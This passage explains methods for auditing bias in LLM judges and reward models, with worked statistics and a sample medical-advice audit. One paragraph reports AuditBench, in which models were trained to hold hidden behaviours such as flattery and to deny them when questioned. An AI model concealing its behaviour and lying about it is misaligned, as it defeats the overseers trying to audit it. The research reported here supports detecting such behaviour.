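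The auditor could also train two copies of the judge on opposite halves of the texts. Each text is then in the training data of only one judge, so comparing the two judges' scores for it cancels out its quality. *TRAP* (2026), a study of how models memorise private data, shows that a single pair of models trained on a random split gives an unbiased estimate of the effect of including a text. The estimate is noisy because it also reflects chance differences between the two training runs.

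An instrument is useful when the auditor wants to estimate the effect of predictability itself, perhaps to apply it elsewhere. In the study by Awuni and colleagues, answers from the judge's own family were 0.69 units more predictable than other answers. If each unit added 0.2 points to an answer's score, familiarity would raise the family's scores by about 0.14 points. This assumes that a familiar house style affects scores in the same way as having seen a text in training, and that the effect is the same for every text and every unit of predictability.

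Even a perfect instrument for familiarity would leave the quality of the answers unknown, because the method works only if the instrument is unrelated to quality.

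## Auditing a bias whose source is unknown

Most of the tests so far start from a suspected source of bias, such as length or familiarity. If a judge favours some answers for a reason nobody has thought of, the auditor doesn't know what to change or control for. The bias is even harder to find if every available judge shares it, because then the judges agree.

Suppose a judge overrates its own family's medical advice. There are four cases:

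- **Named, one judge:** the auditor suspects that this judge rewards the family's headings and that other judges don't.
- **Named, shared:** the auditor suspects that all judges reward the headings.
- **Unnamed, one judge:** this judge scores the advice higher than other judges do, and nobody knows why.
- **Unnamed, shared:** all the judges overrate the advice, and nobody knows why.

The table shows what each design can do in these cases. "Measures" means the design can detect the bias and estimate its size if the design's assumptions hold.

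| Design | Named, one judge | Named, shared | Unnamed, one judge | Unnamed, shared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regression on length or perplexity | Measures, if quality is known or unrelated to the feature | Same | No | No |
| Matched rewrites, style transfer, label swaps | Measures | Measures | No | No |
| Random training exposure, instruments | Measures, for familiarity | Measures, for familiarity | No | No |
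| Stand-ins for the judge's own bad answers | Measures extra favour for its own answers | No | Measures the extra favour but not its cause | No |
| Crossed panel | Measures relative to the other judges | No | Measures relative to the other judges, but not the cause | No |
| Automated search for biases | Detects | Detects | Detects some | Detects some |
| Negative controls | Detect, if the change triggers the bias | Same | Same | Same |
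| Bias directions inside a judge | Detect | Detect | Untested | Untested |
| Trusted anchors | Measure | Measure | Measure the total error but not its cause | Same |

Only anchors can measure an unnamed bias that all the judges share, because the trusted ratings come from outside the panel. Anchors work only if the people who supply those ratings don't have the same bias. The table leaves out planted biases and sensitivity analysis because they show how much to trust a result from one of the other designs, rather than look for a bias in the judge.

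### Searching for a suspect

One response to an unnamed bias is to try to identify it. *BiasScope* (Lai, Ou and colleagues, 2026) automates this search. It starts with seven known biases and has a "teacher" model, Qwen2.5-72B, rewrite the worse answer in each pair to appeal to one of them. When the judge under test picks the rewritten answer, it must explain its choice, then explain it again in more depth. The teacher uses these explanations to propose new biases, which the researchers test on fresh pairs with known correct answers.

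The search found between 14 and 48 biases in each of seven small open-weight judges. Rewriting the worse answers to exploit these biases raised the judges' error rates by an average of 6.9 percentage points. One discovery was a "novelty bias" towards new or unusual information, which an auditor looking only for a preference for familiar text would have missed.

The test used by Lai and colleagues counts a candidate as a bias if it raises the error rate at all. A rewrite with no systematic effect will still change some verdicts, and may raise the error rate about as often as it lowers it, so the test could count many harmless candidates as biases. It also needs answers known to be right or wrong. It can suggest biases to check in an audit of medical advice, but the auditor must still test for them on medical advice.

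The teacher can only propose biases it can recognise and describe, and it may overlook those it shares with the judge. *Chain-of-Models* (2026) gives some reason to worry about shared biases. When one model checked another's answers for the influence of misleading cues, a checker from the same family did worse than one from a different family on three of four biases.

A search for biases can also, by design, discard those that people and the reward model share. *RewardExplainer* looks for biases in a reward model by generating explanations for its scores on 50 pairs of answers. It keeps an explanation only if the model's preference differed from the human one and the score changed as predicted when the researchers added or removed the feature named in the explanation. If people and the reward model both favor confident wording, their preferences will tend to match, and this filter will discard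 the evidence of that bias.

A search that finds nothing is also hard to interpret. *UNMASK* (2026) searches preference data for surface features that predict which answer was chosen. In most parts of the RewardBench 2 benchmark, it found familiar features such as length, though nobody had specified them in advance. In the part about following precise instructions, none of its 95 candidates passed testing. That part may contain no such feature, or it may contain one that the method could not describe.

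### Negative controls

A negative control is a change that should not affect the score. If the score changes anyway, either the judge or the audit is flawed. *RATE* tested whether starting a film review with a vowel changed its score, and this negative control exposed an error in the rewriting rather than a bias in the reward model.

Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, used several negative controls in a study of discrimination. They sent 40,726 requests to five models, most of which asked for decisions about job applications, loans or emergency patients. The applicants' names suggested their race and gender. In one format, a model ranked four applications and could declare ties. The researchers used four kinds of set:

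| | Four copies of one application | Four applications of different quality |
|---|---|---|
| Names suggest different races | Models tied 100% | Models tied 0% |
| Names suggest the same race and gender | Models tied 100% | Models tied 0% |

The lower row contains the controls. On the left, the copies differed only in an irrelevant detail such as a hobby. On the right, the researchers divided applicants from one group into made-up groups, so any average difference between these groups had to be a false alarm.

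The models tied applicants with different hobbies as consistently as applicants of different races, so the ties in the upper left cell are not evidence about race specifically. Without the hobby control, those ties might have looked like models hiding a racial preference once they recognised the test. The researchers relied instead on the sets with applications of different quality.

The controls also showed that the wording of the audit could change one of its conclusions. The researchers asked the models what each request was for. When "a test of fairness or demographic bias" was one of the listed options, the models chose it for 70% of the sets that compared races across different applications and for 74% of the made-up groups, which involved no racial comparison. When the models answered in their own words, without a list to suggest the answer, they mentioned fairness or bias for only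 2% and 5% of these sets.

Rewording the rating instructions did not have a similar effect, although at first it seemed to. Under one new wording, applications with Black names scored 0.32 points lower relative to those with White names. Vohra and Ravikiran then found that their schedule had paired Black names with weaker applications in this part of the study. When they compared the same applications, the effect of the wording was −0.01 points. An auditor who tests a judge with a new prompt on a new sample of answers could make the same mistake.

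An audit of family preference can easily include a test with made-up groups. The auditor randomly divides one model's answers into two fake families and repeats the whole analysis. If the fake families differ by 3 points, a 4-point preference between real families is not convincing.

A negative control needs an irrelevant change, and people can check whether a change is irrelevant. Xu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Inside the Unfair Judge*, tested six kinds of change this way, such as adding a note about what earlier reviewers thought. Human raters compared the original and altered answers on a scale where 3 meant equal. Their average ratings were between 2.94 and 3.04, while some changes moved a model judge's scores by more than a point.

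Passing a negative control shows only that the judge ignores that particular change. A judge may ignore changes to hobbies, headings and reviewer notes and still favour text written by models in its own family.

### Planted biases and detection limits

An audit that finds nothing may have missed a bias. Auditors can estimate how often this happens by planting biases of known size and checking whether the audit detects them. Planting a bias in the recorded scores tests only the statistical analysis, while planting it in a copy of the judge tests the whole audit.

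Vohra and Ravikiran planted differences in their models' rankings of emergency patients:

| Planted difference | Recovered difference | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.03 | −0.12 to 0.17 |
| 0.10 | 0.08 | −0.07 to 0.22 |
| 0.25 | 0.19 | 0.14 to 0.25 |
| 0.50 | 0.48 | 0.33 to 0.62 |

The audit clearly detected the two larger differences, but it could not distinguish the two smaller ones from zero.

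The minimum detectable effect summarises this limit. It is usually the smallest true effect that a study would detect 80% of the time with a 5% false-alarm rate:

$$\text{minimum detectable effect} = (1.96 + 0.84) \times \text{standard error} = 2.8 \times \text{standard error}$$

The 1.96 is the number of standard errors an estimate must reach to be significant, and the extra 0.84 puts the true effect far enough above that threshold for 80% of estimates to exceed it. In the hiring rankings, the standard error was 0.09 positions, so the minimum detectable effect was 0.25. The researchers were checking an earlier study whose largest ranking penalty was only 0.067, so their failure to detect an effect was not evidence against that study's finding.

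Collecting 12,000 more ranked applications reduced the standard error to 0.027. The larger sample was enough to conclude that any penalty for Black names in the hiring rankings was smaller than 0.052 positions. The tests on loans and emergency patients could not rule out a penalty of 0.067, as their minimum detectable effects were 0.132 and 0.232.

Statistics alone cannot show whether an auditor would think of the right test. Checking this requires planting a bias in a model without telling the auditor what it is. For this kind of blinded search, *Distill to Detect* (2026) told an AI auditor to look for an unspecified preference by asking many short, unrelated questions such as "Pick one." Asking each question in a fresh conversation prevents earlier answers from hiding a faint preference.

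*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) provides the largest set of planted faults. The researchers trained 56 models to each have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattery or opposition to AI regulation, and to deny it when asked. An AI investigator could question each model and then make ten guesses about its hidden behaviour. When the investigator could only chat with the model, at least one guess was right in 35.5% of investigations. This rose to 58.0% with the best additional tool, which had another model write varied openings for the target model to continue.

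The result depended heavily on how the researchers planted the behaviour. The best tool succeeded more than 80% of the time on models trained on documents that described the behaviour. It helped much less with models trained on examples of it, and hardly at all when those models had also received the stronger training against confessing. These were chat models rather than judges, but a judge's preference for familiar text probably also comes from examples rather than descriptions, so the lower success rates may be the better guide for judges.

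Even a good detection rate doesn't give the chance that a judge is unbiased. Suppose half of all judges are biased in some way, and an audit detects the bias in 58% of them and never flags an unbiased judge. Of 100 judges, 71 will pass, and 21 of those will be biased. A pass therefore lowers the chance of bias from 50% to about 30%.

### Sensitivity analysis

When an audit finds a difference, a hidden influence may have caused it. Sensitivity analysis estimates how strong that influence would have to be to produce the difference.

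Suppose a judge scores its own family's answers 0.5 points higher than other answers with the same length and the same rating from physicians, with a 95% interval from 0.2 to 0.8. The physicians may have overlooked some aspect of quality, such as clarity, that the judge correctly rewarded. If $b$ is the true family preference, $\gamma$ is what the judge adds for each unit of clarity, and $\delta$ is the family's average lead in clarity among comparable answers, then

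$$0.5 = b + \gamma\delta$$

The auditor doesn't know $\gamma$ or $\delta$, but can try different values:

| Reward per unit of clarity, $\gamma$ | Family's lead in clarity, $\delta$ | Part explained by clarity | Family preference left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.06 | 0.44 |
| 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.20 | 0.30 |
| 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.50 | 0 |

In the second row, subtracting 0.2 moves the lower end of the interval to about zero, so the result would no longer be significant. In the third row, clarity explains the whole difference.

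The auditor can judge whether such values are plausible by comparing them with an influence that is easy to measure, such as length. Suppose the difference in length between the family's answers and the others had accounted for 0.06 points before the auditor controlled for it. Clarity would then have to matter more than three times as much as length to make the result uncertain, and more than eight times as much to explain all of it.

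The same reasoning applies to a bias that all the judges share. If a panel scores one model 0.6 points above another, a shared bias would have to favour the first model by at least 0.6 points to reverse the true order. If the largest shared bias the auditor has measured is 0.2 points, the unknown bias would have to be at least three times as large.

Hidden influences can also conceal a bias, so an auditor should run the same analysis on a result that shows no bias. None of these calculations measures how strong the hidden influence is. Comparing it with length, a known influence, helps only if there is reason to think the hidden influence is no stronger.

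### Bias-bounded evaluation

Feuer, Rosenblatt and Elachqar (2026), in *Towards Provably Unbiased LLM Judges via Bias-Bounded Evaluation*, offer a mathematical guarantee that limits how much a bias can change a judge's scores. They start by altering an answer in a way that should not matter, such as changing its format, and recording how far the scores move. Let $f(D)$ be the list of scores for a set of answers $D$, and $D'$ the same set with one answer altered at random. The judge's sensitivity is the root-mean-square change:

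$$\Delta^* = \sqrt{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert f(D) - f(D') \rVert^2}$$

They then shrink all the scores towards a central value and add random noise. If $M(D)$ is the resulting list, the guarantee is

$$\Pr\big(\lVert M(D) - M(D') \rVert > \tau\big) \le \delta$$

An alteration of the chosen kind will move the final scores by more than $\tau$ with probability at most $\delta$. The proof requires $\tau$ to be greater than $\Delta^*\sqrt{2/\delta}$, where $\Delta^*$ is the sensitivity after shrinking.

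With $\tau = 0.5$ and $\delta = 0.01$, the values in the paper's abstract, the sensitivity must be below 0.035. If reformatting an answer typically moves its score by 0.5 points, the scores must shrink by a factor of about 14. A scale from 1 to 10 would then cover only about 0.6 points.

Shrinking reduces real differences as much as biased ones. Suppose a judge gives its own family an 8 and outsiders a 6, and half of this 2-point lead is bias. After shrinking, the lead is 0.14 points, and half of it is still bias. The noise doesn't change this on average, and the theorem sets only a maximum for the noise, so the guarantee would hold with almost none. Across four judges, the adjusted scores kept a correlation of 61% to 99% with the original rankings, so the method preserved much of the original order, including any part that came from bias.

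The guarantee covers the answers and kinds of alteration that the auditor tested. Feuer and colleagues state that it extends to unknown biases only if the effects of those biases are no larger than those of the measured ones. Nobody can check this condition for an unmeasured bias. The guarantee also concerns how much a score changes, not how far it is from the correct score. If the judge overrates prose from its own model family and reformatting leaves that prose recognisable, both versions get the same undeserved credit, which cancels out when the method compares their scores.

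### Bias directions inside a judge

If different biases leave a common trace inside a judge, an auditor might detect a bias without knowing its source. As a language model reads a text, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers called an activation. *Inside the Unfair Judge* examines how these activations change when an answer carries a cue that should not affect its score. The researchers used seven kinds of cue, including claims about who wrote an answer, made-up citations and notes about earlier reviewers. Using only the cases where a cue moved the score by at least 2 points out of 10, they calculated the direction in which the activations had shifted.

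Adding this direction to the activations for an ordinary answer changed its score much as the cue had done, and subtracting it from the activations for a biased case brought the score back towards normal. As negative controls, the researchers added a random direction of the same size or the direction for a different bias. The table shows how many points the scores of Llama-3.1-8B moved:

| Cue | Its own direction | Another bias's direction | Random direction |
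|---|---|---|---|
| Claims marked as lacking citations | 1.62 | 0.71 | 0.21 |
| Most earlier reviewers disliked the answer | 3.43 | 1.38 | 0.31 |
| The author belongs to a disliked group | 2.65 | 1.04 | 0.28 |
| No human has reviewed the answer | 1.13 | 0.51 | 0.18 |

Each direction is therefore partly specific to its cue, but what the directions have in common gives some hope of detecting an eighth bias that nobody has named. A simple predictor based on the directions also predicted which answers would lose points because of a cue. On three benchmarks it had not seen, it ranked a penalised answer above an unpenalised one 82% of the time, compared with 63% for a language model that read only the text.

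However, those benchmarks contained new questions with the same seven kinds of cue. To find out whether the directions generalise to unnamed biases, researchers would have to calculate them from six kinds of cue and test them on the seventh. Familiarity is also a problem because the method defines normal activations from ordinary answers written by six strong models. If the judge likes the prose of such models, that preference is already part of what the method treats as normal.

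Work on reward models also starts from named biases. In *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention*, Shinoda, Nishida and Nishida (2026) looked for individual units in a reward model whose activity followed one of five features, such as length or exclamation marks, and fixed those units at their typical values. Accuracy on a benchmark of style and substance rose from 68.0% to 68.6% for one reward model and fell from 71.3% to 71.2% for another.

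### What reward models inherit

Developers build a reward model from a base language model, and the reward model may keep the base model's preferences. An auditor can therefore treat the base model's family as the reward model's family, even though the reward model doesn't write answers of its own to prefer.

*Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) compared ten leading reward models built on Llama or Gemma. Each model scored every word in its vocabulary as an answer to questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" The Llama models gave relatively higher scores to words about individual achievement, such as "success", and the Gemma models to words about relationships, such as "love". The same difference appeared in the probabilities that the base models gave these words before any reward training.

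The researchers then trained their own reward models on both base models with identical preference data and settings, so any remaining systematic difference had to come from the choice of base model. With 77,000 preference pairs, the gap narrowed early in training but did not close. About 100,000 pairs from another dataset largely removed it. Even that many pairs did not close the gap between models built on Qwen and those built on Llama or Gemma. Another group's models still showed a large gap after more than 630,000 pairs, possibly because that group used a training method designed to preserve more of the base model.

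This design can detect a bias that comes from the base model even if no one has guessed what the bias is. A developer can train reward models from two different base models on the same data, then look for any answers on which they disagree. As in a crossed panel, the disagreement doesn't show which reward model is right, and the comparison can't reveal a bias that both base models share. Single words are also much simpler than medical advice, although the researchers cite earlier work that found similar patterns in longer responses.

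In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) looked for familiarity in full answers. They measured how predictable 4,800 answers from 24 models were to each of ten language models. From each language model's predictability score for an answer, they subtracted the median of the other nine models' scores. This removes most of what makes a text predictable to language models in general and leaves what makes it unusually familiar to one of them.

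Fein and colleagues found that the scores from all five reward models they tested were correlated with this measure of familiarity. The average strength of the correlation was only about 0.1, but for particular language models it reached 0.2 to 0.4, sometimes positive and sometimes negative. Squaring the larger figures suggests that familiarity to one model could be associated with 4% to 16% of the variation in the reward rankings. The study did not hold quality fixed, so the correlations are not estimates of bias.

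They also found that removing one direction from a reward model's activations reduced simple biases such as length bias, but they consider sensitivity to a model's style too complex for this method. Correcting a known bias can also create the opposite one. Developers of several newer reward models had tried to remove the reward for length, but these models gave lower scores to correct mathematics solutions after another model had made the solutions wordier. An auditor should therefore repeat the audit after any correction.

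### One audit from start to finish

Suppose a company uses a language model to judge medical advice from its own model family against advice from a rival. The judge rates its own family's advice higher, and nobody knows whether that advice is better. The results below are invented. If the judge is a reward model, its base model's family counts as its own, and the auditor must first put rewards and expert ratings on a common scale, because reward scores have no fixed unit.

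1. **Set the standard and the smallest bias that matters.** The company writes down what makes advice good and decides that a bias of 0.3 points would change its decisions. The difference between the judge's score and an expert's score for the same answer has a standard deviation of 1.5. With 400 answers from each source, the standard error is 0.106, so the minimum detectable effect is 0.30.

2. **Collect anchors.** Physicians who don't know the authors or the judge's scores rate a random sample of 400 answers from each source. Choosing only answers on which model judges disagree would save money, but it could hide a bias that the judges share.

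3. **Run a negative control.** The auditor randomly splits each source's answers in half and combines the halves into two fake families. The judge overrates one fake family by 0.04 points more than the other, well within the margin of error. A large difference would have meant repairing the audit before going further.

4. **Plant a bias.** The auditor adds a harmless phrase to the answers in one fake family and trains 20 copies of the judge to reward it by about 0.3 points. Another 20 copies get similar training without the reward. Analysts who don't know which copies are which report a bias in 16 of the first group and 1 of the second. If they had found only five of the 20, a clean result in the next step would have meant little.

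5. **Compare the judge with the panel and the experts.** Three judges from unrelated families score the same answers. The audited judge favours its family by only 0.05 points more than they do, with an interval from −0.10 to 0.20. Compared with the physicians, however, it overrates its family by 0.40 points more than the rival, with an interval from 0.19 to 0.61.

The possible combinations support different conclusions:

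| Favours its family more than the panel does | Overrates its family compared with the experts | What the company may conclude |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | The judge has a bias that the panel doesn't fully share. Replacing it may help. |
| Yes | No | The panel probably underrates the family. There is no case for correcting the judge. |
| No | Yes | The judges probably share a bias. Adding similar judges will not help. |
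| No | No | Any bias between these two sources is probably below the detection limit. |

The invented result belongs in the third row. The company can subtract 0.40 points from its family's average lead on this kind of question and report the interval with it. It can't subtract 0.40 from each answer's score, because the bias may be concentrated in a few answers, and it can't apply the figure to legal advice. It also can't yet say that familiarity is the cause.

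6. **Look for the cause.** An automated search suggests that the judge rewards headings. Matched rewrites on new answers show that headings add 0.2 points, and physicians confirm that they don't improve the advice by the written standard. The family uses headings in 80% of its answers and the rival in 30%, so headings explain 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.10 points of the 0.40. The company can remove headings before judging, but the other 0.30 points still have no known source. If the rewrites had shown no effect, the estimate of 0.40 would still stand, because it doesn't depend on knowing the cause.

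7. **Test how easily the result could be wrong.** The physicians would have to underrate the family by 0.40 points relative to the rival to explain the whole gap, or by 0.19 to make it statistically uncertain. The auditor splits the physicians into hospital doctors and general practitioners, and the two groups' estimates of the gap differ by 0.10. An error of 0.40 would be four times that difference, which makes it less likely but doesn't exclude a preference that both groups of doctors share.

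If the experts had instead found no gap, the company could have kept using the judge for this comparison and reported a detection limit of 0.3 points. It would have needed new anchors whenever the judge, the kind of question or the models being compared changed, because it could not predict where else a bias would appear without knowing its source.
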